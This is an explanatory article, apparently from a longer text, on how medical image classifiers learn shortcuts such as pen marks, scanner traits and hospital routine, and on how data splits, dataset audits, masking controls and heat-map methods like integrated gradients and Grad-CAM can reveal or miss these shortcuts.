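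A model can do even worse when a cue reverses than when it disappears. In another experiment by Pezeshki's team, a network learned to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no rule based on shape could score above 75%. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained on grey copies of the digits scored about 73% on both.

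On fresh images coloured like the training ones, the rule "go by the colour" would be right at least 80% of the time and would beat the network that had learned shapes. A developer choosing on a validation set with the same colouring would therefore pick the colour rule, which is the worse choice for any other use. Likewise, making better use of the ink raises a model's score on any validation set drawn from P.

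### When the model uses both the ink and the lungs

Most real models probably combine the pen mark with what they have learned about anatomy, rather than relying on the mark alone. Such a model can fail in a way that the AUC does not show.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds. The odds of illness are the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 75% has log-odds of about 1.1. Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence simply add up, provided that they are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones. In the invented collection, a model that combined everything correctly would compute

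log-odds = ln(0.20/0.80) + anatomy + mark = −1.39 + anatomy + mark.

The first term is the log-odds before anyone looks at the image. The anatomy term is positive if the lungs look diseased and negative if they look healthy. The mark term is ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89 for an image with a mark and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 for an image without one.

In the collection, subtracting 2.25 for a missing mark is correct, because a radiologist has looked at the image and drawn nothing on it, which is good evidence that the patient is healthy. In use, the mark is missing because nobody has looked at the image yet. Its absence is then no evidence about the patient's health, but the model still subtracts 2.25.

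If a patient's lungs provide evidence of +2.5, adding the starting point gives 1.11, or a 75% probability of illness. The missing mark lowers the total to −1.14, or 24%, so a model that flags everyone above 50% misses this patient. To be flagged without a mark, a patient needs lungs whose appearance is 38 times more common among the ill than among the healthy. If the model ignored the missing mark, four times would be enough.

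When the model is in use, every patient's score drops by the same 2.25, so the order of the patients doesn't change. The AUC depends only on that order, so it equals the AUC of the anatomy term alone.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the anatomy term follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of +1.125 among ill patients and −1.125 among healthy ones, and a standard deviation of 1.5 in both. On the marked collection, the AUC is 0.975 and the model finds 87% of the ill patients at the 50% threshold. On clean images, the AUC is 0.86, which many people would still call good, but the model finds only 5% of the ill patients at the same threshold. A paper that reported only the AUC on clean images would make this model look usable, even though it would be nearly useless to a hospital that kept the original threshold.

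In this simplified example, lowering the threshold would solve most of the problem. If the team knew that no image in use had a mark, it could add the 2.25 back and flag 43% of the ill patients, as many as a model could flag from the anatomy alone at a threshold of 50%. But the team would need labelled, unmarked images to discover that the threshold was wrong.

The ranking itself gets worse in other cases, such as when some images in use have marks unrelated to disease. Technicians at another hospital might write on the films, for example. If half the images there had such marks, among ill and healthy patients alike, the model would add 2.89 to some patients' scores and subtract 2.25 from others at random. In the bell-curve example, the AUC would fall to 0.70, well below the AUC from anatomy alone.

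Gradient starvation can also leave the anatomy term weak. The calculation above assumes that the model learned as much about lungs as it would have without the ink. If the ink slowed that learning, the AUC on clean images falls too, and reaches 0.5 if the model learned nothing about lungs. Finally, the network might have learned to look for disease only near a mark, instead of adding the two cues. It would then have no basis for scoring an unmarked image, even if it had learned what diseased tissue looks like.

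### Splitting one collection in different ways

A developer who doubts a test score often starts by changing the split. Each of the several standard ways to divide one collection can reveal a different fault.

| Split | How it works | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Assigns each image to a set by chance | A model that has memorised individual training images |
| Stratified | Also keeps the share of ill patients equal in all sets | A score distorted by an unlucky draw |
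| K-fold | Cross-validation with k parts, each serving once as the test set | A score that depends on which images happened to be in the test set |
| Grouped by patient | Puts all of a patient's images in the same set | A score inflated by recognising patients from the training set |

Stratification matters most for small collections. A random test set of 100 images from the invented collection could easily have anywhere from 12 to 28 ill patients, and stratification fixes the number at 20. But it doesn't make the marks any less informative. A developer who had recorded which images had marks might stratify by that as well, which would make the test set resemble the training set even more closely.

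K-fold cross-validation can be falsely reassuring. If a developer divides 10,000 images into five parts of 2,000, each of the five models learns to use the pen marks, which also appear in its test part. Nearly all the accuracies would be between 93% and 95%. This agreement shows that the score doesn't depend on how the images happened to be split, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the model is reliable in general.

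Grouping by patient, which puts all of a patient's X-rays in either the training data or the test data, prevents train-test contamination, where the same or related examples are in both. Hospital patients often have several X-rays within a few days, with the same disease and the same label. A network can learn to recognise a patient by an unusual rib or a pacemaker and repeat the label from that patient's training images. This counts as a correct diagnosis when the X-rays are split at random, but it doesn't help the network diagnose new patients.

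### CheXNet and the patients in both sets

The first version of *CheXNet* (2017), a paper on pneumonia, illustrates the problem. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. To compare the network with earlier models on 14 diseases, they split the collection at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They don't mention grouping the X-rays by patient.

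The collection has between three and four images per patient on average, so a random split of the images almost inevitably puts some patients in both the training and test sets. If a patient has four X-rays and one is in the test set, each of the other three had a 70% chance of going into the training set, so the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. For a patient with two X-rays, the chance is 70%, and for a patient with only one, it is zero. The paper doesn't report how many patients were in both sets.

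On this split, the network's AUC for pneumonia was 0.763, compared with 0.713 and 0.633 for the two earlier models. The paper does not show how much of that performance came from patients who also had X-rays in the training set. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the choice of split had been shown to make no significant difference to performance. If that referred to different random draws, it does little to rule out an effect, because every draw would have had a similar overlap. The paper's main comparison with radiologists used separate labels, which four radiologists had assigned to 420 images from ChestX-ray14. The paper does not say whether the patients in those images had other X-rays in the training set.

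The mistake is easy to make with data that somebody else has already split. In *Split by patient and not study?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sthyland told a group at Stanford that many patients in its newly released dataset had X-ray studies in both the training and validation sets. The group confirmed that it had not split the data by patient, but said that no images from PadChest, the collection in question, were in the test set. For those images, the overlap could mislead a developer choosing between versions of a model, but would not directly inflate the final score.

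Suppose that Rajpurkar's team had grouped its images by patient, and that the collection had pen marks like those in the invented example. Recognising a patient would no longer help the network, and the score would be a fair estimate for new patients from the same source. But radiologists would have marked the new patients' films too, so a rule that reads only the mark would still have an accuracy of 94% and an AUC of 0.925. The O'Reilly account fits this pattern, since its team had separated the data properly and the model still learned the ink.

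All four splits divide a collection whose data all came through the same process, so none of them can turn P into Q. Splitting by hospital or date can make the test distribution differ from the training distribution, but only in the ways the hospitals or periods differ.

Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, describes a hypothetical dataset in which images with a disease come from one manufacturer's scanners and images without it come from another's. The two manufacturers' images look very different, so a model can classify the training images perfectly by recognising the manufacturer. It would also score 100% on another random sample of the original images. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a test set where each manufacturer supplied half the images of each class. To build that test set, someone had to suspect the scanner and deliberately break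 its link with the disease.

### Models that tie on the test set and differ in use

Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models, because the network's internal numbers start at random values and the training images are usually shown in random order. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They looked for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each area, they trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random values. They compared the copies on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In every area, some copies with much the same held-out score differed on the stress tests.

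A hypothetical pair of X-ray models shows how large such a difference could be. Both have an AUC of 0.925 on the test set, but one reads only pen marks and the other reads only lungs. On images without pen marks, the first model's AUC falls to 0.5 and the second's stays at 0.925. A developer who sees only the test-set AUC has no reason to prefer either model.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the best score on the development data requires a rule that will not work in use. They classify the surgical ink as structural. If the pen marks add information that the rest of the image doesn't contain, training for the best score will favour a model that uses them, whatever the seed. If every marked tumour is also plainly visible, a model can do just as well without the ink, so the seed may determine whether the model uses it.

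The two kinds of failure can occur together. All copies of a model might use the ink, because it improves their predictions, but differ in how much they learned about lungs. Training several copies and scoring each on unmarked images would help to separate the two failures. If all the copies get worse by a similar amount, the data are probably at fault, and retraining with another random seed won't help. A wide spread means that some copies learned more about the disease than others, and that the held-out score could not show which ones. A team that checks one copy thoroughly and later retrains the model, even on the same images, has to check the new copy as well.

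## Searching the data for artefacts that predict the label

Artefacts such as pen marks are in the image files before training, so a team can search for them without a model. The search, or audit, begins with where the files came from.

### Tracing the images and labels

For each group of images, the auditor records the hospital, the dates, the X-ray machine and every program that later cropped or compressed the files. Above all, the auditor checks whether these details are the same for ill and healthy patients, unlike in Kooi's example with two makes of scanner. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used a COVID-19 collection from Henry Ford Health as their clean reference. Both groups of patients in it came from the same hospitals between March and October 2020, and each label came from a PCR test within seven days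 of the X-ray.

Leakage can also depend on how the labels were made. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used a program to extract diagnoses from radiologists' notes on hip X-rays. They acknowledge that a radiologist with several images and other information about the patient may report a fracture that one of those images doesn't show. A model can't get that image's label right by finding the fracture, so any cue to the hospital's routine becomes more useful for predicting the label.

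The auditor can't rely on the files' metadata (the fields that machines and staff fill in). *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* comes from a practice where up to half of the roughly 500,000 X-rays taken each year lack a properly encoded side, left or right. Software can fill some gaps from the image itself. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* presents a program that identifies a chest X-ray's projection, the direction in which the beam passed through the patient, with an AUC of 1.00. An auditor can use such a program, but its accuracy also means that a diagnostic model can detect the projection from the image. Technicians usually X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from the front, in bed, so the projection is a clue to how ill a patient is.

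### Counting visible artefacts

Next, a reviewer looks at the images at full size, with those of ill and healthy patients in separate groups. An unusual typeface or a black border is easier to notice when only one group has it. Three hundred images from each group is a reasonable start, because if an artefact occurs on 1% of a group's images, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The reviewer may still miss an artefact as faint as the pen marks in the O'Reilly account.

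After browsing, the auditor lists the artefacts and records which images in a fresh sample have them, this time without knowing the labels. Somebody who knows that a patient had a tumour will look harder for ink. Each artefact then goes into a table against the label. If a share *a* of the ill patients' images and a share *b* of the healthy patients' images have the artefact, a rule that uses nothing else has

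AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

In the invented collection described earlier, where the artefact appears on 90% of one group and 5% of the other, this again gives 0.925. An artefact that appears on 30% of one group and 20% of the other gives only 0.55. Both differences would be statistically significant in a collection of 100,000 images, so the auditor should judge them by their size.

Repeating the count within each hospital also helps. Suppose hospital A supplies 300 ill and 300 healthy patients, and hospital B supplies 60 ill and 540 healthy ones. A round side marker appears on 90% of A's images and 10% of B's, whether or not the patient is ill. Over the whole collection, 77% of ill patients and 39% of healthy ones have the round marker, which gives an AUC of 0.69. Within either hospital, the AUC is 0.5. The marker therefore predicts illness only because it indicates the hospital, and covering it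 up would leave every other sign of the hospital in place. Counting separately can also reveal associations that don't appear in the combined data. Badgeley and colleagues found that 15 of 19 patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture across their whole collection, and that each of the other four was associated with fracture on at least one scanner.

An artefact that predicts the label does harm only if a model can detect it. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) rated each recorded attribute of a collection on *utility* (how strongly it is associated with the label) and *detectability* (how well a model can infer it from the image). They tried this on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. The year of the photograph and the image's original height and width ranked as the greatest risks. The patient's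 age had a utility of 0.035, compared with 0.052 for the year, but a detectability of only 0.112, compared with 0.862 for the year.

The researchers had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions, yet a model could still infer the original height. Height probably matters because it indicates the type of camera or the clinic, which affect much else in the picture. The researchers used an artificial attribute of the same utility to estimate that a model relying on such a cue could lose about 0.2 AUC in the worst case.

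Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically have exposed known shortcuts such as digital watermarks and chest drains. This is true only if somebody had recorded which images had them, because the procedure ranks the columns of a table, and these tables rarely include a column for pen marks.

### When the score is too good

A team with a test score, even from a rough first model, can compare it with what experts achieve on the same images. A much better score is a reason to recheck the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, and it reached an AUC of 1.00 on the collection's test images. Some infected people have normal-looking lungs, so a perfect score from X-rays alone is hard to believe. The same model's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61 on images from three other sources. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had a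 lower AUC on its own test set, 0.78, but stayed between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other three.

You can't tell from a model's score alone whether it relies on shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues examined two models for detecting hip fractures. An earlier model by Gale and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99, which did not change when the test compared patients with similar backgrounds. The model by Badgeley's team had an AUC of 0.78, but did no better than chance under a similar test.

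### Training a model on what should be uninformative

Counting works only for artefacts that people have thought of and can recognise. A stronger test is to train a model only on material that should contain no information about the disease, such as image borders, text markers or metadata. If the model still predicts the label, the data contain a cue that a diagnostic model could use, even if nobody has identified it.

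Paul Yi and colleagues did this in 2021 with 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders from MURA, a collection published by Stanford. The X-rays contained text markers that showed left or right, or gave the technologist's initials. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, the researchers trained three networks of the same type to distinguish normal from abnormal X-rays. One received the original images, another the images with a black box over the markers, and the third only the markers.

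The network that received only the markers had an AUC of 0.638. A few letters at the edge of an X-ray can't show a broken wrist, so the markers must have been associated with the diagnosis some other way. Perhaps certain technologists worked mostly in the emergency department. Medical Xpress's *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying they could not determine which aspect of the markers was responsible.

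The other two networks show why this result is weak evidence about any particular model. The network trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.844, and the one trained with the markers covered had an AUC of 0.857. The markers carried information about the diagnosis, but a network could do at least as well without them, so it would be wrong to attribute a fixed part of the 0.844 to them. The three scores also don't show how much worse the first network would have done on images without markers, because the second network was trained on covered images from the start. A radiologist inspected heat maps for 500 test images and judged that the first network emphasised the markers in 89% of them, which suggests that it used the markers. Measuring how much it depended on them would require testing the same trained network on edited images.

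An AUC is only "clearly above 0.5" if chance can't easily explain it. For a model with no information, the standard error of the AUC on *m* ill and *n* healthy test patients is roughly

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 200 patients in each group, a model that is only guessing will score between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time, so a score of 0.55 is weak evidence of an artefact. With 2,000 in each group, the range is 0.48 to 0.52. The training and test sets must also have no patients in common, or the model may score well by recognising patients and the auditor may mistake this for evidence of an artefact.

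A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence than a high one, because the cue may be absent or the model may have had too few images to learn it. The auditor can test this by adding an artefact, such as a small grey square on 60% of ill patients' images and 40% of healthy patients' images, and training the model again. By the formula above, a model that detects the square should reach about 0.6. If the score stays at 0.5, the model could have missed a real cue too, so the first score is no reassurance that the data are free of them.

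### Choosing what to black out

Cutting out text markers is fairly simple. It is harder to remove everything that a doctor would use for the diagnosis and leave the rest. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried several ways of doing it on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks to recognise five conditions, using five versions of the images:

- the full image
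- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle over the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle containing the lungs.

The rectangle covers a large part of a chest X-ray, including most of the heart, but the networks trained and scored on images with it blacked out still did well. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUCs across the versions were between 0.85 and 0.93.

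Chance is too low a baseline for these figures, because the shoulders, neck and abdomen still give an idea of a patient's age and sex, which are related to disease without being artefacts. Sourget and colleagues therefore also trained a simple model on only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's projection. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The AUCs for the images without lungs were considerably higher, so those images contained predictive information beyond these three facts.

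Some of the networks' success may have come from real signs of disease that the mask had missed. To check, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a selection of the images. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, still visible because only the outline of the lungs was black. Leftover signs of disease are therefore unlikely to explain most of the networks' success, though this relies on the judgement of one person, who did not know the projection and also found the full images difficult.

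Another possible explanation is that the networks recognized individual patients. The article describes splitting the images 80/20 but doesn't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. The networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on full images from another collection, ChestX-ray14. That would fit either a cue peculiar to PadChest or recognition of its patients. Part of the drop could also be because the new images included lungs and the training images didn't.

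The resident's enlarged heart shows that the right mask depends on the disease. Blacking out the lungs removes the main evidence of pneumonia but leaves the main evidence of an enlarged heart. Pen marks need a different control, because radiologists often draw directly on the lung, and blacking out the lungs would remove the ink along with the disease. An auditor who suspected ink would do better to extract the strokes and train a network on those alone, as with Yi's third network.

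Masks can also introduce information. A black mask that follows the edge of the lungs still shows how large they are and where the heart presses against them, and fluid at the bottom of the chest can shorten its shape. A network can diagnose some patients from this outline even though the pixels inside it have been removed.

Sourget and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a second collection, Chákṣu, which has 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it partly by comparing the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma.

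| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, cut out as a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc blacked out as a rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks did well with the disc and poorly without it, which suggests that they used the right part of the eye. But the network did best when the cut-out followed the disc's outline, which shows the disc's size most clearly. The researchers then enlarged the cut-outs slightly for one group of patients and not for the other. The network trained on outlined discs reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Because that network responded strongly to the size of the cut-out, its earlier score of 0.78 may partly reflect disc size as well as the cup.

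A rectangle hides an organ's outline, but its size still varies with the organ's height and width. Using an identical rectangle on every image, large enough for the biggest lungs in the collection, removes that information too but covers more of the surroundings. The position and length of Yi's black boxes could likewise reveal something about the markers beneath them. Training a model on the masks alone, drawn as white shapes on a black background, is a direct check. Whatever AUC it reaches can be achieved from the masks without using the images.

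### Predicting fractures from hospital routine

Metadata alone, without any images, can serve as a control. Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in New York, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also had two sets of background variables. One described the patient, including age, sex and any recent fall. The other described how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

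A model using only the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. The model using only the image reached 0.78, and adding the image to the hospital variables brought no improvement. Much of this is to be expected, since a doctor who suspects a broken hip will request the X-ray urgently. But it means that an image model could score well by detecting how the hospital had handled the patient.

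The researchers trained models to predict each background variable from the X-ray, and all 19 were predictable to some extent. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order. The order's priority could therefore be predicted from the image about as well as the fracture could.

They then tested whether their fracture model relied on such information. They matched each fracture in the test set with the most similar X-ray without a fracture, so that the two groups had nearly the same backgrounds. The AUC was 0.76 when they matched only age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched all the patient variables, and to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) when they also matched the hospital variables. Matching only age and sex, as some teams do, would not have revealed the problem.

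The design of the model probably made the result more extreme. To save time, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin fracture line could easily have disappeared, leaving the model little to use except the scanner. Gale and colleagues kept the resolution high and zoomed in on the hip joint, and their model still had an AUC of 0.99 after matching, though there were fewer variables to match on.

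### Cues that nobody can see

Images from different scanners differ in contrast and sharpness, which also vary with the settings technologists choose and the software that processes the image. These differences affect the whole image, including the diseased tissue, so an auditor can't circle them or isolate them by blacking out the lungs.

Zhang and colleagues trained two separate networks, which they called "shortcut detectives", to detect differences in contrast and sharpness. For the first, they took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. The network could only learn to tell the halves apart by contrast, since none of the patients had any disease to find. They trained the second network on sharpness in the same way.

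Before using the networks, the researchers checked them on the Henry Ford images. Neither network should be able to separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, because both groups came from the same hospitals in the same months. Across five network designs, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. This check matters because the disease itself might change an image's contrast, which would cause a false alarm. When the researchers deliberately altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the matching network separated the groups perfectly.

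They then applied the networks to other collections. In the last row, the task was to tell real X-rays from ones made by an image generator.

| Collection | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and synthetic X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

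An AUC of 0.05 is as much of a warning as 0.95, because swapping which group is called positive turns one into the other. The COVIDx model is the one that scored a perfect 1.00 and then failed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe the three collections in the middle as free of these shortcuts, which is slightly too generous. BIMCV's AUC of 0.56 has a confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57, which excludes the 0.50 expected by chance, although a difference that small would not help a model much.

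Each detector finds only the property it was built to find. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) kept the whole image and chose an absurd label, to show how much else an X-ray can contain. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how they trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at over 25,000. The networks predicted both with what *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls moderate accuracy.

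Patients at different clinics may well have different diets, and each clinic has its own X-ray equipment, so a model could predict diet from signs of the equipment even though knees don't show what people eat. Some of the signal could also be ordinary biology. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink, and a knee X-ray can probably reveal a patient's sex, since Badgeley and colleagues found that a hip X-ray can. An auditor who uses this method should therefore compare the result with a prediction from age, sex and weight alone.

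Hill's team tried to remove the cues, with little success. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one such element would learn another it had not used before. An auditor who covers one artefact therefore has to run the control again.

A list of visible marks would not include the year, the scanner or the contrast. If the metadata record such a property, the auditor can test whether a model can predict it from the images and whether it correlates with the label. That test and the masks will both miss a cue that nobody recorded and that appears in the lungs as well as the borders. The best protection against such a cue is a collection in which ill and healthy patients were imaged at the same hospitals, on the same machines and in the same months, because the cue is then unlikely to be associated with the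 disease.

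## Using heat maps to see what the model relies on

A heat map can help a team find an artefact that nobody thought to look for, as happened with the pen marks. An attribution method scores each pixel's contribution to the model's output, and a drawing program turns the scores into colours. The heat map therefore depends on the method and the colour scale as well as on the model.

### How integrated gradients works

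The conference slide and the O'Reilly book both name integrated gradients, which Google Cloud offered in AI Explanations, as the method that showed the pen marks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which compares the image with a baseline, a second image that stands for the absence of any content. It needs the baseline because a pixel can only raise the score relative to what the pixel would otherwise have been. For photographs and X-rays, the baseline is usually all black.

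A simpler method would use only the gradient, which is how steeply the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. This fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 however much brighter the pixel gets. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the pixel would get no credit for a score that it produced alone. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the image:

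attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline and F is the model's score for one answer, such as pneumonia. As α goes from 0 to 1, the X-ray fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i during the fade, and the method multiplies it by the pixel's value minus its baseline value. In the levelled-off example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

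A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m images along the fade:

attribution of pixel i ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps at 20 to 300. They also proved that the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. If the model gives an X-ray a score of 0.92 and the black image a score of 0.02, the attributions should add up to 0.90. A developer can check the sum and increase the number of steps if it is far off.

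The property fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Starting from a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a related method, Shapley-Shubik, gives half to each. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, acknowledges that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

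### A black mark on a black baseline

The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value in the image and its value in the baseline. If the two values are the same, the pixel's attribution is zero, however much the model uses it.

A hypothetical model looks for dark pen strokes by comparing a pixel *p* with its neighbour *n*. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the model's score is 2 × (n − p). On a marked image, the stroke is black (p = 0) and the neighbour is grey (n = 0.4), so the score is 0.8. Without the stroke, both pixels would be 0.4 and the score would be 0.

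| Baseline | Stroke pixel | Neighbouring pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0 − 0) × (−2) = 0 | (0.4 − 0) × 2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| White | (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2 | (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

With the black baseline, the heat map assigns all the attribution to the grey pixel beside the stroke and none to the stroke itself. On a real X-ray, the map could show a faint outline around the stroke without highlighting the stroke. The method's inventors advise developers to check that the model's score for the baseline is near zero, but that check misses the problem here because the black image has no contrast and so scores near zero.

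The white baseline gives the stroke a large positive attribution, but it gives none to white pixels, such as those in the letters of a side marker. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) therefore used both baselines in *XRAI*. A pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, so every pixel can receive attribution from at least one baseline. In their photograph of a black beetle, the black baseline highlighted the bright background but left the middle of the beetle blank. Using both baselines highlighted the background and the middle of the beetle.

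A developer can also choose a grey baseline by accident. Many programs rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a baseline of zeros is mid-grey and the method overlooks mid-grey pixels.

The table also shows that an attribution is not the same as the effect of removing part of the image. Painting over the stroke with its neighbour's grey would lower the score by 0.8, but the stroke's attribution is not 0.8 in any of the three rows.

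### Regions and coarse maps

Kapishnikov's team designed XRAI because single-pixel attributions can be erratic even when their sum over an object is fairly stable. The program cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales, runs integrated gradients with both baselines, and adds up the attributions in each segment. It then builds the map by repeatedly adding the segment with the most attribution per unit of area. The finished map ranks regions, which people find easier to read than scattered dots.

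Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer of the network. This layer holds a set of small grids, each recording where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. It then enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray. If a 14 × 14 map covers an image of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide. A pen stroke would appear as a broad blob at best, and if the blob lay over the lung, a viewer might easily think the model was relying on the lung.

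### Most of the attribution can be invisible

The simplest heat map gives the largest attribution full brightness and scales the rest in proportion. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that this shows little more than the top 500 pixels. In a photograph of a fireboat, those pixels held only 7.7% of the total attribution. A heat map would have to show around 150,000 of an image's million or so pixels to display 80% of the attribution, and this was true of all three attribution methods they tried.

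A heat map can look mostly black because a few pixels have very large values. In the map of the fireboat picture, the brightest pixels together held 75% of the total attribution, but the brightest of them had about 25 times the attribution of the faintest. On a screen with 255 levels of brightness, that faintest pixel would be at level 10, which looks black. The researchers clipped the scale so that the top 1% of pixels all had full brightness. This reduced the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the faint pixel to about level 50. For a photograph of a diseased retina, the clipped map showed many small haemorrhages that the unclipped map did not.

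Someone looking for artefacts can miss a pen mark if the map shows one bright patch on the lung and the mark is too dim to see. Scaling every map separately also causes a problem, because strong and weak attributions then look equally intense and a viewer can't compare one patient's map with another's. *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook on chest X-rays from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, describes this second problem.

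### Do the maps point to the right place?

One way to test heat maps is to compare them with the places where radiologists see disease. Researchers did this for seven heat-map methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely radiologists agree.

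Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside an outline 29% less often. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the model had an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point was on a device in only 36% of cases, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Heat maps may also locate pen marks poorly, since these are thin and irregular too. The comparison can't show whether the attribution method highlighted the wrong place or the model recognised the finding from something outside the outline.

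Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for collapsed lung and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They had four criteria:

- **Location.** The map should match the area that experts marked.
- **Dependence on the model.** The map should change when the researchers replace the network's learned numbers with random ones.
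- **Repeatability.** Two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar maps.
- **Reproducibility.** Networks of different designs should give similar maps too.

Every method failed at least one test. The researchers scored how well each method located the disease, with 1 being perfect. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lung, while a network trained specifically to outline the disease scored 0.404. The researchers also tried a "map" that highlighted the same average area for every patient, regardless of the image. It scored 0.142 for collapsed lung and 0.465 for pneumonia, and only XRAI scored significantly higher on both sets.

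Not all of these failures matter when the aim is to find artefacts. An accurate map of a model that relies on chest drains would score badly on location, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Two separately trained networks may also rely on different cues, in which case their maps should differ. Failing the second criterion is more serious. A network whose weights are random numbers has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes when the weights are randomised can't be showing much of what the network learned. Five of the eight methods failed this test for collapsed lung, and two of those, integrated gradients and XRAI, also failed it for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions.

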